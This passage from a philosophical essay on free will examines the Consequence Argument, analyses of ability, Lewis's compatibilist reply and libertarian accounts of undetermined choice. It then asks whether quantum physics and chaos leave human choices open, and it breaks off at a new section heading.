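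Van Inwagen repaired the argument by adopting the "might" reading. He now calls a truth untouchable if no human being has ever been able to act in such a way that, if they did, it might be false. An earlier repair used exact access, which a person has to an outcome if she can ensure that outcome but nothing more definite. Someone tossing a coin, for example, can ensure that it lands heads or tails, but not which. According to Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), in *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'*, Lynne Rudder Baker objected that on this definition no one has exact access to anything except the whole actual world. If she is right, the conclusion follows whether or not determinism is true, so the argument shows nothing about determinism.

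Another repair keeps the meaning of N but weakens the rule. David Widerker, and later Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield, proposed inferring N*q* from N*p* and □(*p* → *q*). A single premise, N(H & L), then gives NP in one step. But if agglomeration fails, N(H & L) is a stronger claim than NH and NL taken separately, and it needs its own defence.

Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, removes this worry by proving that Beta is valid for untouchable truths. On his account, a truth is untouchable if it would still have been true whatever anyone had done, out of all the things they were able to do. Suppose that *p* and *p* → *q* are both untouchable. Then both would still have been true whatever anyone had done that they were able to do, and so would *q*, since it follows from them. So *q* is untouchable too. The proof relies on the principle that if certain things would be true in a given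 case, whatever follows logically from them would be true too. This principle is part of David Lewis's standard logic for counterfactual conditionals.

This makes the argument valid but requires stronger premises. It must now be true that no one can act in such a way that the laws might be false, not only that no one can act in such a way that they would be false. Hausmann leaves open whether the premises are true.

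Van Inwagen (2025), in *Ginet's Principle*, also gives a version of the argument that does not use Beta. He calls a possible world a "might-world" if someone is able to do something such that, if they did it, that world might be the actual one. He assumes that every might-world has the same laws as the actual world and is exactly like it at some time. If determinism is true, only the actual world meets both conditions, and the chairman does not resign in that world. But if he had been able to resign, some world in which he resigns would have been a might-world. So he was not able to resign. To resist this argument, someone has to reject one of the assumptions about the past and the laws, or show that "able" does not mean what van Inwagen thinks.

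### "He could have, if he had chosen to"

Long before the Consequence Argument, compatibilists held that to say the chairman could have resigned is to say that he would have resigned if he had chosen to. David Hume proposed this conditional analysis of "able" in the eighteenth century, and G. E. Moore, whose version Austin criticised, and A. J. Ayer developed it in the twentieth. The analysis makes the ability to do otherwise compatible with determinism. Even if the actual past determined that the chairman would not resign, it can still be true that he would have resigned if part of that past, his choice, had been different.

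The analysis would also explain why the Consequence Argument fails. Even if the chairman had tried to change the laws of nature or the remote past, he would not have succeeded, so lines 4 and 6 are true. But if he had tried to resign, he would have succeeded, so line 7 is false. The analysis still limits what he was able to do, since he would not have flown home by flapping his arms even if he had chosen to.

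Incompatibilists reply that this analysis only moves the question back to whether the person could have chosen differently. The chairman would have resigned if he had chosen to, but if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature entail that he chose to lie.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives a counterexample. A psychological condition makes Danielle unable to want to touch a blond dog. Her father, unaware of this, brings home a blond Labrador puppy and a black one and tells her to pick up whichever she likes. She happily picks up the black one. If she had wanted to pick up the blond one, she would have, because then she would not have had the condition. So the analysis implies that she was able to pick it up, but clearly she was not.

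Danielle's case refutes the conditional analysis but not compatibilism. We judge that she couldn't pick up the blond puppy because she has a particular condition, which would stop her in an indeterministic world too. That gives us no reason to think that the chairman, who has no such condition, was also unable to choose otherwise merely because his choice had earlier causes.

The analysis also wrongly denies abilities that people have. In notes for a paper he did not live to write, Lewis mentions a man with a stammer who can say a word, but not if he tries too hard. He also mentions Lloyd, a skilled Australian Rules footballer who was able to score and tried to, but unluckily missed. Austin's putt raises the same problem. In *Nihil Obstat*, their commentary on the notes, Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle (2020) explain that it would not help to say that Lloyd would *probably* have scored, because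 an amateur may be able to kick a goal even though he usually misses.

### Abilities as dispositions

Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara, among others, have tried to improve on the conditional analysis by treating abilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. A fragile glass is disposed to break when something strikes it, and it remains fragile even if nothing ever does. Similarly, a person may be disposed to do something when she tries to do it, and she keeps this disposition even when she doesn't try.

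Philosophers had already learned that dispositions are not simple conditionals. Suppose an engineer has rigged a fragile glass to harden the instant anything touches it. The glass is fragile now, but it would not break if we struck it, because it would first lose its fragility. Philosophers call such dispositions finkish. In 1997, Lewis analysed them in terms of the intrinsic property that makes the glass fragile, such as its internal structure. Roughly, the glass is fragile if, were we to strike it and it kept that structure for long enough, the blow and the structure would together cause it to break.

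Sekatskaya and Schurz apply this idea to people. On their definition, someone has the ability to do something if she has some intrinsic property that, together with certain conditions, would cause her to do it if those conditions held while she kept the property. For the ability to play the violin, the property consists of her skills and beliefs, and the conditions include having a violin at hand and deciding to play. To allow for people like Lloyd, we could require only that she succeed in a suitable proportion of cases.

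Determinism is compatible with abilities of this kind. A glass is still fragile even if the past and the laws of nature entail that nothing will ever strike it. Likewise, the chairman still has the power to say "I resign", and to respond to reasons for saying it, even if the past and the laws entail that he will not use that power.

An incompatibilist will reply, as in the case of the expert golfer, that being able to do otherwise takes both a general skill and the opportunity to use it, which Austin called an "all-in" ability. A pianist locked in a room without a piano still has her skill but cannot play. Perhaps the chairman's past deprives him of the opportunity to resign in the same way. Compatibilists answer that the locked door would stop the pianist whatever she decided, whereas nothing would have stopped the chairman if he had decided to resign.

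Danielle also remains a problem. She is strong enough to lift a blond puppy, so if trying would be enough to make her lift it, an account that mentions only trying implies that she is able to. Vihvelin and others therefore emphasise a person's capacity to evaluate her reasons and respond to them. Sekatskaya and Schurz instead require that the alternative action cohere with the agent's "personality frame", because purely conditional accounts attribute too many abilities to people. Either addition might give the right result about Danielle, but the dispute is then about whether the chairman had the capacity to choose differently on that occasion or only a general capacity that he failed to use.

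### Lewis's reply

Lewis's reply to the Consequence Argument does not depend on any particular analysis of ability. In a 1981 paper, "Are We Free to Break the Laws?", he treated the argument as an attempt to reduce compatibilism to absurdity. Applied to the chairman, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that determinism is true, and that the chairman lied but was able to resign.
2. The remote past and the laws entail that he lied. So if he had resigned, the remote past or the laws would have been different.
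3. So he was able to do something such that, if he had done it, the remote past or the laws would have been different.
4. So he was able to change the remote past or break a law of nature.
5. No one is able to do either, so he was not able to resign.

Lewis accepts steps 1 to 3 and rejects step 4. Step 2 is less strange than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that everyone needs some account of what would have happened if a determined event had gone differently. If determinism is true, any such account must allow for a difference in the past or in the laws. This applies even to events that have nothing to do with free will, such as a leaf falling a minute later than it did.

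Lewis thought that if the chairman had resigned, the laws would have been slightly different. History would have been exactly the same until shortly before his decision, when a small event that the actual laws rule out would have occurred. Lewis called such an event a divergence miracle. Perhaps a few extra neurons would have fired, and the thought of his members' trust would have struck him more forcefully. Everything after that, including his decision to resign, would have followed the actual laws. Strictly, a statement that is in fact a law would have been false, and so would not have been a law, because laws have no exceptions.

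Lewis then distinguishes two senses of being able to break a law. In the strong sense, someone can do something such that, if he did it, the act itself or something it caused would break a law. A man who could run faster than light, or throw a ball faster than light, would have this ability. In the weak sense, someone can do something such that, if he did it, a law would have been broken, though not necessarily by his act or by anything it caused. The chairman was able to break a law only in the weak sense, because if he had resigned, the miracle would have happened before his resignation and helped to cause it. We find it incredible that anyone could break a law in the strong sense, and Lewis agrees that no one can.

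If Lewis is right, the distinction shows where the formal argument goes wrong. If "no one has a choice about the laws" means that no one can falsify them in the strong sense, line 6 is true but the step to line 7 fails. The chairman can resign, which would make it false that he lies, even though he can't do anything that makes a law false. If it means that no one can falsify the laws even in the weak sense, Beta is valid, as Hausmann showed, but line 6 is false.

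Some philosophers reject Lewis's theory and hold that if the chairman had resigned, the laws would have been the same, so the past would have been at least slightly different all the way back to the Big Bang. A compatibilist can then reject line 4 instead of line 6, a strategy that Sekatskaya and Schurz trace to John Saunders in 1968. The chairman's resignation would not have caused the different past, so he is no more able to change the past than he is to break the laws on Lewis's view.

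Pruss (2010), in *Lewis on what we can do*, identifies the principle Lewis has to deny: if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did A, then I can make B happen. As stated, the principle is false. I can go to the meeting, and if I went, the sun would still have risen this morning, but I cannot make the sun have risen. An incompatibilist could avoid this counterexample by restricting B to things that did not happen, such as a violation of the laws.

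The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Thinking about Free Will*, van Inwagen's collected essays on the subject, gives an example that also counts against the restricted principle. Alice has a button in front of her and no desire to press it, so she doesn't. She says that she could have pressed it, but would have done so only if she had wanted to a moment earlier. So she was able to do something, and if she had done it, the recent past would have been different. Nobody would conclude that she can change the past, and the example doesn't involve determinism. But van Inwagen would deny that Alice could have pressed a button she had no desire to press, since he argued in 1989 that people are able to do otherwise only on the rare occasions when it isn't clear to them what to do.

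### Miracles and promises

Van Inwagen's main answer is that compatibilists have to credit ordinary people with the power to work miracles, whatever they say about causes. Suppose that the past and the laws of nature entail that Tim will drink three martinis at tonight's reception. The next day Sophie, a soft determinist (someone who believes that determinism is true and that we have free will), tells him that he should have stopped at two, and insists that he was able to. According to van Inwagen, anyone who can now prevent what the present state of the world and the laws make inevitable can work miracles.

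The fact that stopping at two martinis is consistent with the laws of nature does not answer the objection. Being in Jerusalem is also consistent with them, but someone in another country who claimed to be able to be there thirty seconds from now would be claiming miraculous powers. Van Inwagen also makes the point without the word "miracle", saying that Tim has an "ancestrally contra-causal ability", meaning that Tim is able to do something that he will not do unless something causally impossible happens first.

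Lewis's 1981 reply assumes that determined people can do ordinary things that they do not do, and argues that this does not give them incredible powers. But it does not explain why Tim can stop at two while nobody can reach Jerusalem in thirty seconds, when either would require a departure from the actual laws or past. Beebee, in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, defends Lewis against van Inwagen but argues that Lewis's view of laws does not let him rule out that we are able to perform miracles. She thinks he needs a broadly conditional account of ability. Such an account would give the right verdicts here, since Tim would stop at two if he tried, but nobody would reach Jerusalem in time however hard they tried.

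In unfinished notes, Lewis suggests a different account, on which a person is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to his doing it. An obstacle is a robust preventer, something that would cause him not to do it and would still be there if things were slightly different. Shackles, paralysis and the distance to Jerusalem are obstacles. The gust of wind that spoils Lloyd's kick is not one, because a tiny change would have removed it, and whatever tipped Tim towards his third martini may not be one either. Determinism is not in itself an obstacle, because the details that determine what someone does could easily have been slightly different.

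Lewis extends this to preferences. He can order lager even though he prefers bitter, as long as his preference is not overwhelming. If the chairman's reasons for lying and for resigning were finely balanced, he was able to resign, but if he was terrified of disgrace, perhaps he was not. Beebee and colleagues doubt that the strength of a preference is a good guide to whether it is robust. Suppose Helen adores bitter and can barely stand lager, but the bitter barrel is nearly empty. If things had been a little different and the barrel had run out just before she reached the bar, she would have ordered lager despite her overwhelming preference. The account also leaves it unclear what counts as "a little" different, and an incompatibilist will ask why other possible circumstances should matter to what Tim could do in his actual ones.

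In van Inwagen's other example, you are a soft determinist who has come to believe, perhaps because God told you, that you will answer "Yes" to an important question next week. Your best friend, whose life depends on the answer, begs you to promise to say "No". You want to reply that you can't honestly promise because you won't be able to keep your word. But your friend, also a soft determinist, points out that on your own view you may well be able to say "No". Van Inwagen is not sure what the best reply would be.

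I do not think the soft determinist is stuck. It is dishonest to promise something you firmly believe you will not do, whether or not you are able to do it. A man who knows he will stay in bed tomorrow should not promise to come jogging at six, even if he could get up. So you can refuse because you know that you will say "Yes". Your friend may be rightly exasperated, since you are predicting your future answer instead of deciding it. But anyone who reliably knows their choices in advance is in a strange position on any view, including van Inwagen's.

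Van Inwagen does not claim to have refuted compatibilism. He advises compatibilists to accept that Tim has the ability and argue that it is harmless. If it is causally determined that Tim will have three martinis, it is also determined that he will not exercise his ability to stop at two, so no impossible event will happen. Similarly, a pane of glass may be causally determined never to break, although it would break if a brick hit it. Van Inwagen even rejects an argument by his own teacher, Richard Taylor, that an ability nobody can ever be found exercising is no ability at all. Taylor challenged anyone who claims such an ability to prevent something causally determined. But no one could obey the command "Do something that you are not actually going to do" either, and that does not show that people are able to do only what they actually do.

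### What "can" holds fixed

The dispute may seem to be about the meaning of "can". Lewis proposed in 1976 that something can happen if it is compatible with certain facts, and that context settles which facts. He can speak Finnish, unlike an ape, if we consider only his larynx and nervous system, but not if we also consider that he has never learned the language. Similarly, resigning is compatible with the facts about the chairman's voice, intelligence and character, but if determinism is true, it is not compatible with the whole past and the laws of nature. So the compatibilist might be right in everyday conversation and the incompatibilist right in a philosophy seminar.

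Van Inwagen rejects this truce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that both sides mean by "able" what ordinary speakers mean when they are deliberating and believe that each of their options is open to them. He and Lewis cannot both be right, although neither is confused. This seems correct about the chairman. When the members ask whether he could have told the truth, they want to know something that bears on whether to blame him, and it would not satisfy them to hear that the answer is yes in one conversation and no in another. (If Frankfurt is right about responsibility, blame does not depend on the answer at all.)

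Both sides agree that the past and the laws of nature limit what we can do, but they disagree about how. Incompatibilists hold that a person can do something only if his doing it could be a continuation of the actual past under the actual laws. Ginet described our freedom as the freedom "to add to the given past". Incompatibilism follows almost immediately from this, since determinism allows the actual past only one continuation. Compatibilists answer that the limit is causal. We can't do anything that would cause the past to be different or cause a law to fail, because causes come before their effects and nothing we do produces exceptions to the laws. On this view, the chairman could have resigned, although he would have done so only if something beyond his control had been slightly different.

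Incompatibilists have the simpler principle, and it fits the way we think about the past when we deliberate. The chairman takes the missing money as given and asks what he can do now. But his deliberation does not require him to hold fixed every detail of his brain at that moment, and he knows too little about those details to do so. A compatibilist can also explain why he takes the money as given, since nothing he does tonight will cause it to be back in the account. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls Lewis's reply decisive, which is too strong. Lewis shows that accepting that no one breaks the laws does not commit us to the claim that no one could have acted in a way that would have required different laws. He does not show that this second claim is false, and many people still find it obvious after he explains the difference.

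In his late notes, Lewis argued that we know we often have a choice about what to do, and that we know this better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument against it. We don't know whether determinism is true, so for all we know, we have choices in a deterministic world. He concluded that choice and determinism really are compatible. The weak point is the step from "for all we know" to "really". If we don't know whether a mathematical conjecture is true, it doesn't follow that it could be either true or false. Beebee and colleagues suggest that Lewis would answer that we already know that either the conjecture or its negation is impossible, whereas we don't already know that either choice with determinism or choice with indeterminism is impossible.

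A libertarian who trusts the Consequence Argument will instead say we know that determinism is false. If we know that the chairman had a choice, and that no one in a deterministic world has one, we can infer that our world is not deterministic. She would then have learned something about the laws of nature without doing any physics, which many compatibilists consider a stronger reason to doubt the argument than anything in its premises.

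## How an undetermined choice could be the agent's own

Libertarians believe that free choices are undetermined, so they need to explain why such a choice is something a person does rather than an accident that happens to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* groups their accounts by what each says about the cause of the choice. On event-causal accounts, earlier events in the person, such as her wanting something, cause the choice without guaranteeing it. On agent-causal accounts, the person herself causes it, and this is more than events inside her causing other events. On non-causal accounts, a free choice need not have a cause.

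### Kane's businesswoman

The best-known event-causal account comes from Robert Kane, who defines free will as the power to be the ultimate creator and sustainer of one's own ends. Kane (2009) argues in *Libertarianism* that a person is ultimately responsible for an action only if she is at least partly responsible for anything that was sufficient to produce it. If the chairman's cowardice was enough to make him lie, for example, he is ultimately responsible for the lie only if his earlier choices helped make him a coward. If he was already cowardly enough to guarantee those choices, he must be partly responsible for that cowardice too, through still earlier choices. The regress can end only with choices that had no sufficient cause, which Kane calls self-forming actions. Kane thinks many other free actions can be determined, provided that they come from a character partly formed by self-forming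 actions.

Kane thinks that self-forming actions occur when people are torn. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She believes she should stop and get help, but her ambition makes her want to go on. Kane suggests that a conflict like this stirs up chaos in the brain and makes it sensitive to chance events in individual neurons. One network of neurons carries her moral reasons and another her ambitious ones, and each creates noise that hinders the other. She chooses when one network reaches a threshold of activity. Nothing determines which will reach it first, but she has reasons for either choice and will endorse the reasons for the one she makes.

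To explain how the businesswoman could be in control, Kane treats chance as an obstacle to what someone is trying to do. A man arguing with his wife swings his arm at her glass table, and undetermined events in his nerves might weaken the blow. If the table breaks, he can hardly say "Chance did it, not me". Kane also imagines three assassins who each kill a prime minister. Undetermined movements in their arms left one with a 50 per cent chance of success and another with 80 per cent, while the third was certain to succeed. All three are equally guilty, so having less control over whether you succeed need not make you less responsible when you do. Kane says that the businesswoman is trying to make both choices at once, since the brain can work on several tasks in parallel. Whichever choice she makes, she has succeeded in something she was trying to do.

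The examples of the table and the assassins show that people can be responsible for outcomes that depend partly on chance. But the businesswoman has two conflicting aims, whereas each of those men had only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear what it would mean to try to make a particular choice, rather than to try to make up one's mind, and that trying to make two incompatible choices at once seems irrational. It adds that the husband is responsible because he swung his arm freely. The businesswoman's efforts would have to be free too, and Kane needs to explain what makes them so. He answers partly that her earlier choices shaped the character behind her efforts, but this can't explain a child's first self-forming choice, because she has made no earlier ones.

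Alfred Mele has a good reply to the worry about children. If a small boy decides not to snatch his sister's toy, he deserves a little credit even if there was a chance that he would snatch it. His decisions then affect how likely he is to behave well later, so his responsibility can grow over the years. This makes the problem of the first choice less daunting, though someone who thinks that chance rules out responsibility will deny that the boy deserves any credit.

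The second effort creates another problem. Suppose an assassin wants to kill both the prime minister and the president, and fires a gun whose barrel swings at random between them. He is guilty whichever of them dies, but which one dies is not up to him. If the businesswoman contributes only two competing efforts, she seems to be in the same position. If she stops, we praise her for choosing to help instead of going to her meeting, and her two efforts do not explain that choice.

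Mele has also described an account in which chance comes in earlier, by affecting which beliefs come to mind during deliberation, and the chairman's judgement of what is best then determines his decision. This takes away little control, since nobody fully controls which thoughts come to mind. But the account fits badly with the usual reasons for being an incompatibilist. If it was not up to the chairman which thoughts came to mind, and those thoughts determined his decision, then by the reasoning of the Consequence Argument his decision was not up to him either.

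### Torn decisions and the disappearing agent

Mark Balaguer's event-causal account focuses on choices where the agent's reasons are tied. Pereboom, in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, quotes Balaguer's example of Ralph, who must decide whether to stay in Mayberry or move to New York. In Mayberry he can marry Robbi Anna and manage the local Der Wienerschnitzel, while in New York he might play for the Giants and star on Broadway. He feels equally drawn to both, and in the end just decides to go.

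On Balaguer's account, Ralph's decision is free if his conscious reasons and thought leave both options open and nothing else influences which one he chooses. Ralph then chooses consciously and on purpose, and Balaguer argues that someone whose reasons are tied could not hope for more control than this. Kane treats chance as an obstacle to the agent, whereas on Balaguer's account the absence of a determining cause protects the choice from outside interference. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Balaguer develops this theory without necessarily endorsing it. *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* (Balaguer 2018) defends the weaker claim that we have no good scientific reason to believe people lack this sort of freedom.

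Pereboom thinks that on any event-causal account of undetermined choice, the agent does not settle which decision she makes. To settle it, in his sense, she would have to determine which decision occurs and make the difference between them. Suppose that a woman's moral reasons favour one decision, her self-interested reasons favour another, and the two sets are equally strong, so that each decision is 50 per cent likely. On an event-causal account, only events cause anything, and all the relevant events leave open which decision she makes. So nothing, including the woman herself, settles it. Pereboom uses tied reasons because they make the problem vivid, but he thinks it also arises when one decision is more likely than the other.

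Mele and Laura Ekstrom reply that people make decisions, just as we say that Sam, not his intentions and skills, sinks a free throw. Pereboom agrees that event-causal theorists can keep talking this way. But these theorists also believe that the only causes of Sam's sinking the shot are events, such as his intending to shoot. When reasons are tied, the events involved leave the decision open.

Randolph Clarke gives a better reply in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and “Disappearing Agents”*. He points out that if a decision is undetermined, nothing beforehand settles it. He argues that the woman's making the decision settles it, and she is the one who makes it. Pereboom answers that her making the decision and the decision are the same event, and an event cannot cause itself. Since he takes settling to be a kind of control, and event-causal theorists take control to be causal, he concludes that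 Clarke has not shown how she exercises that control.

Clarke adds that event-causal theorists can accept that people cause things. Water dissolves sugar, even if this consists entirely in events in the water affecting the sugar. Similarly, a woman's decision might be her causing herself to have an intention, and this might consist in her reasons causing the intention. She would then settle the matter by causing something, although her reasons had not settled it beforehand. Pereboom objects that she does not cause her own causing of the intention, so this isn't control over something she causes. He could insist that real settling requires the person to cause something in a way that does not consist in events causing it, but Clarke thinks that would assume what the argument is meant to prove. Mele (2024), in *On a Disappearing Agent Argument*, also focuses his criticism on the notion of settling.

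Clarke seems right that the agent has not disappeared, since the reasons are hers and she makes the decision. But he grants that the problem of luck remains, since she might have decided differently given exactly the same past. Čeč (2017), in *The Disappearing Agent*, advises event-causal libertarians to admit that torn decisions are partly arbitrary. This is easy to accept in Ralph's case, because neither of his options is wrong, but harder in the businesswoman's, since we would blame her for leaving the victim.

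### Choices that the person causes

Agent-causal libertarians say that an undetermined choice is a person's own because she causes it. Thomas Reid gave an early version of this view in 1788, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argued that the determination of someone's will is an effect and must have a cause. If the person himself was the cause, he acted freely and deserves the credit or blame, but if some other being was the cause, the act belongs to that being. Roderick Chisholm's "prime mover unmoved" is a twentieth-century version of the same idea. On this view, nothing earlier determines that the person will cause her choice. She controls it through her power to cause it, which belongs to her as a whole and lasting thing and not to an event in her history.

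Classical compatibilists objected that this starts a regress. Locke thought it absurd to ask whether a man can will what he wills, because we would need one act of will to determine another, and so on for ever. Timothy O'Connor avoids the regress by treating a decision as a person's causing herself to have an intention, so she doesn't need an earlier act to cause the decision. Chisholm suggested instead that when someone causes something to happen, she thereby also brings about her causing of it. Pereboom uses this idea to explain how someone who causes her arm to rise also causes her decision to raise it, without doing anything extra.

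If only the person causes the intention, however, it is hard to see what her reasons contribute. O'Connor answers that a desire explains her decision if she already had it, believed that the action would help to satisfy it, and caused in herself an intention to act in order to satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with explaining a brush fire started by lightning. If we explain the fire by saying that the brush was dry, we mean that the dryness helped to cause it. We would not accept the explanation merely because the fire had a certain feature. A desire that had no influence on the decision seems just as poor an explanation.

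Clarke once developed a combined account that avoids this problem. Leo has reasons to tell the truth and reasons to lie, and each set has some chance of causing the decision it favours. But by a law of nature, neither decision will occur unless Leo himself causes it. If he decides to tell the truth, he and his reasons for doing so both cause the decision. Some philosophers doubt that the two kinds of causing can work together in this way.

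The agent clearly does not disappear on this account. But the rollback argument still applies, since Leo might have caused a decision to lie with everything beforehand exactly the same. Pereboom replies that the difference between the two cases is not luck, because it lies in Leo's exercise of his power. That is true if causing a decision in this way is an exercise of free will, but critics such as Shabo want libertarians to explain why it would be. Agent causation makes the person the source of the difference but doesn't explain how she selects one option over the other. An agent-causal libertarian can answer that every explanation stops somewhere, and that the person is a better place to stop than the remote past.

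Many philosophers doubt that a person could cause anything except through events. When the sun causes sunburn, we can say that the cause is an event, its radiation striking the skin. Clarke argues that if all other causation works this way, we need a strong reason to make an exception for people. Some recent philosophers hold that substances, not events, are the basic causes throughout nature, so people are no exception. But then an electron might also be an undetermined cause of what it does, and if electrons don't have free will, free will must require something more.

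Agent causation does not require indeterminism. Ned Markosian and Dana Nelkin have each defended versions in which people cause their actions even though earlier events determine them to do so. Pereboom thinks undetermined agent causation would make us responsible, but he doubts we have it. He thinks it would be an incredible coincidence if undetermined choices always fitted the laws of physics.

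### Choices without causes

Carl Ginet argues that a free basic action, such as a decision, must be uncaused. If earlier events caused it, even without determining it, whether it occurred would depend on chance and would not be up to the person. The action is hers because she is its subject and because it has what Ginet calls an "actish" quality, meaning that it seems to her as if she is directly making it happen, though he does not think that she really causes it.

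Ginet also has to explain how someone can act for one reason and not another. A woman wants her glasses, which are in a room where her friend is asleep. She would also like to wake him for his company, but knows that he needs sleep. She goes in. According to Ginet, she acts on her desire for the glasses if she remembers that desire and intends her entering the room to help satisfy it, and if she has no such intention about her desire to wake him. But suppose that only the desire for company caused her to go in. Many philosophers would then say that she went in for company, whatever she intended.

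Pereboom accepts that non-causal accounts escape his argument, since they do not explain control in terms of which events cause which. But he objects that Ginet says the person makes her action happen and makes a difference to when it happens, and both sound like causing. The feeling of acting cannot replace causing in an account of control. Ginet allows that someone could produce an event with this feeling, which he calls the "actish" quality, by stimulating a person's brain when she had no desire or intention to do anything. That would hardly be an exercise of her control. Hugh McCann and others say instead that being active is a basic feature of actions that nobody can explain in other terms. This avoids the example, but leaves us with little to say about what control is.

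The claim that free actions are uncaused also conflicts with everyday evidence. Tony goes to the shop for a chocolate cake because his wife asked him to. If she had asked for carrot cake, he would have bought that, and if she had asked for nothing, he would have stayed at home. Her request seems to be one cause of his trip. Many ordinary actions are like this, so if free actions must be uncaused, people rarely act freely. Some non-causal theorists avoid this result by allowing free actions to have causes that do not determine them.

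### Whether physics leaves choices open

For any of these accounts to be true of us, determinism must be false. Most also require undetermined events in the right place, usually in the brain at the moment of choice. Quantum mechanics seems the obvious place to look for them. Physicists describe a system by its wave function, which changes deterministically according to the Schrödinger equation. But the wave function gives only probabilities for the results of a measurement, and interpretations of the theory differ on what happens when one result appears.

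On the textbook interpretation, the wave function collapses at random to one of the possibilities. Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber proposed in 1986 that such collapses happen spontaneously, whether or not anyone measures anything. If either view is right, determinism is false. David Bohm's 1952 theory is deterministic. Particles always have exact positions, the wave function guides them, and we need probabilities only because we do not know exactly where the particles started. Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of 1957 is also deterministic, because the wave function never collapses and every possible result occurs in some branch of reality. If a quantum event tipped the businesswoman's decision, she would stop in one branch and walk on in another, and the laws would guarantee both.

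Bohm's and Everett's deterministic theories aim to match the predictions of standard quantum mechanics, so experiments that confirm those predictions do not show whether the world is deterministic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports nothing close to a consensus on which interpretation is correct, and concludes that we have no good evidence that determinism is true. We do not have conclusive evidence that it is false either.

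In *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) argue that physics already counts heavily against determinism. According to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a particle cannot have an exact position and an exact momentum at the same time. They infer that there could be no complete description of the world at an instant, which determinism requires. They add that measurement results seem to be random, that Bell's theorem seems to rule out hidden variables (unknown facts that would fix the results), and that the many-worlds interpretation does not explain why we see only one result.

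All of these points are open to dispute. If particles do not have exact positions and momenta, a description can be complete without including exact values for them. The wave function might be the complete description, and it evolves deterministically unless it collapses. Bell's theorem and the experiments count against local hidden variables, which rule out faster-than-light influences between distant events, but they do not refute Bohm's theory, which allows such influences. Everett's supporters explain why we see one result by saying that each observer sees only what happens in their own branch. Someone may find these theories implausible without having evidence against them.

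Even if there is chance among particles, it may not affect choices. Averages over huge numbers of particles can be very stable, which is why we can predict the orbits of the planets centuries ahead. Potter and colleagues reply that the brain is more like the weather. In the 1960s, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz reran a computer simulation of the weather with its starting numbers cut to fewer decimal places, and the results eventually looked nothing like those of the first run. Physicists call such systems chaotic, because tiny differences in them grow into large ones. One simulation of three black holes orbiting each other was sensitive to differences smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atomic nucleus.

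Potter and colleagues argue that a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information, while a quantity with endlessly many decimal places would typically contain an infinite amount. So they think a real object's position is exact only up to some decimal place, and there is no fact about the digits beyond it. If a chaotic system's future depends on those missing digits, its present state does not fix its future.

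The argument is weakest where it infers missing digits from finite information. The state of a single quantum bit takes two exact numbers to specify, though measuring it yields at most one ordinary bit of information. A limit on what we can store and retrieve is therefore compatible with exact states. Limited precision does not imply indeterminism either. Lorenz's computer kept only a few decimal places, but it would produce the same simulated weather every time from the same starting numbers. Potter and colleagues accept this about simulations but think nature is different, so they need a reason to believe that the laws leave the next state open when the digits run out.

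They have a stronger case that some quantum chance, if it is real, affects the brain. A large molecule in a cell undergoes about a hundred trillion collisions a second, and neurons fire noisily. But they locate the openness in the activity of the whole brain, not in a single quantum event that tips a decision from within one neuron. They find little evidence that such events generally sway neurons, and none that decisions in mammals generally depend on one firing. This might suit Balaguer or Kane, but it doesn't establish how likely the alternatives are. If the businesswoman had one chance in a trillion of walking on, her choice would be undetermined, but it would hardly be the balanced conflict that Kane describes.

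Potter and colleagues conclude that philosophers should stop organising the debate around whether free will is compatible with determinism. They say that an undetermined world already contains alternative possibilities, so the question is how an organism controls which of them occurs, which they address in a companion paper. They are right that control is the harder problem for libertarians, since on their view a storm also has many possible futures but does not choose among them. But the compatibility question still matters, because if people could control their actions in a deterministic world, libertarians would have to explain what an open future adds.

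C. A. Campbell and O'Connor have argued instead that our sense of choosing is evidence that our choices are undetermined. Many philosophers find it incredible that the feeling of making a decision could be evidence about the laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that if I feel myself falling, I can infer that the laws of nature allow things to fall. That is a fair point, but falling feels different from standing still, whereas Ralph's decision to move to New York might feel exactly the same to him whether or not something in his brain had already determined it.

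## Free will in a determined world

Compatibilists can agree that Ralph's decision might feel the same to him whether or not something in his brain had already determined it, and they think it might also be just as free. They describe what a person's control over his actions is, much as a mechanic might describe what working brakes do. In a deterministic world, some brakes would work and others would fail, and compatibilists think the same is true of human self-control.

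A compatibilist account of free will should at least separate the people we blame from the people we excuse. Suppose the chairman lies tonight. He might do it under no pressure, to keep his position. He might do it because a stranger has threatened to hurt his daughter if he doesn't. Or he might be a compulsive liar, who lies about trivial things as readily as about the accounts and would have lied even if the truth had suited him better. Determinism, if true, applies equally to all three lies, so a compatibilist has to find the difference between them elsewhere.

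### Acting as one wants

Thomas Hobbes held in the seventeenth century that a person is free if he finds "no stop" in doing what he has the will or desire to do. David Hume took a similar view in the eighteenth. This kind of freedom is compatible with determinism, since people in a deterministic world would often find nothing stopping them from doing what they want.

The chairman who lies to keep his position is free by this standard. So is the chairman who lies to protect his daughter, if we follow Hobbes, who thought that a man acts willingly when he throws his goods into the sea for fear that the ship will sink. Compatibilists in this tradition more often treat being compelled by someone else as the standard example of unfreedom. The compulsive liar is a harder problem for them, because he wants to lie and nothing stops him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person in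 the grip of hallucinations may also do exactly as she wants without acting of her own free will. Adding that the compulsive liar would have told the truth if he had chosen to doesn't help, because the conditional analysis fails here for the same reason it failed in the case of Danielle and the puppies.

### Jones and the unused device

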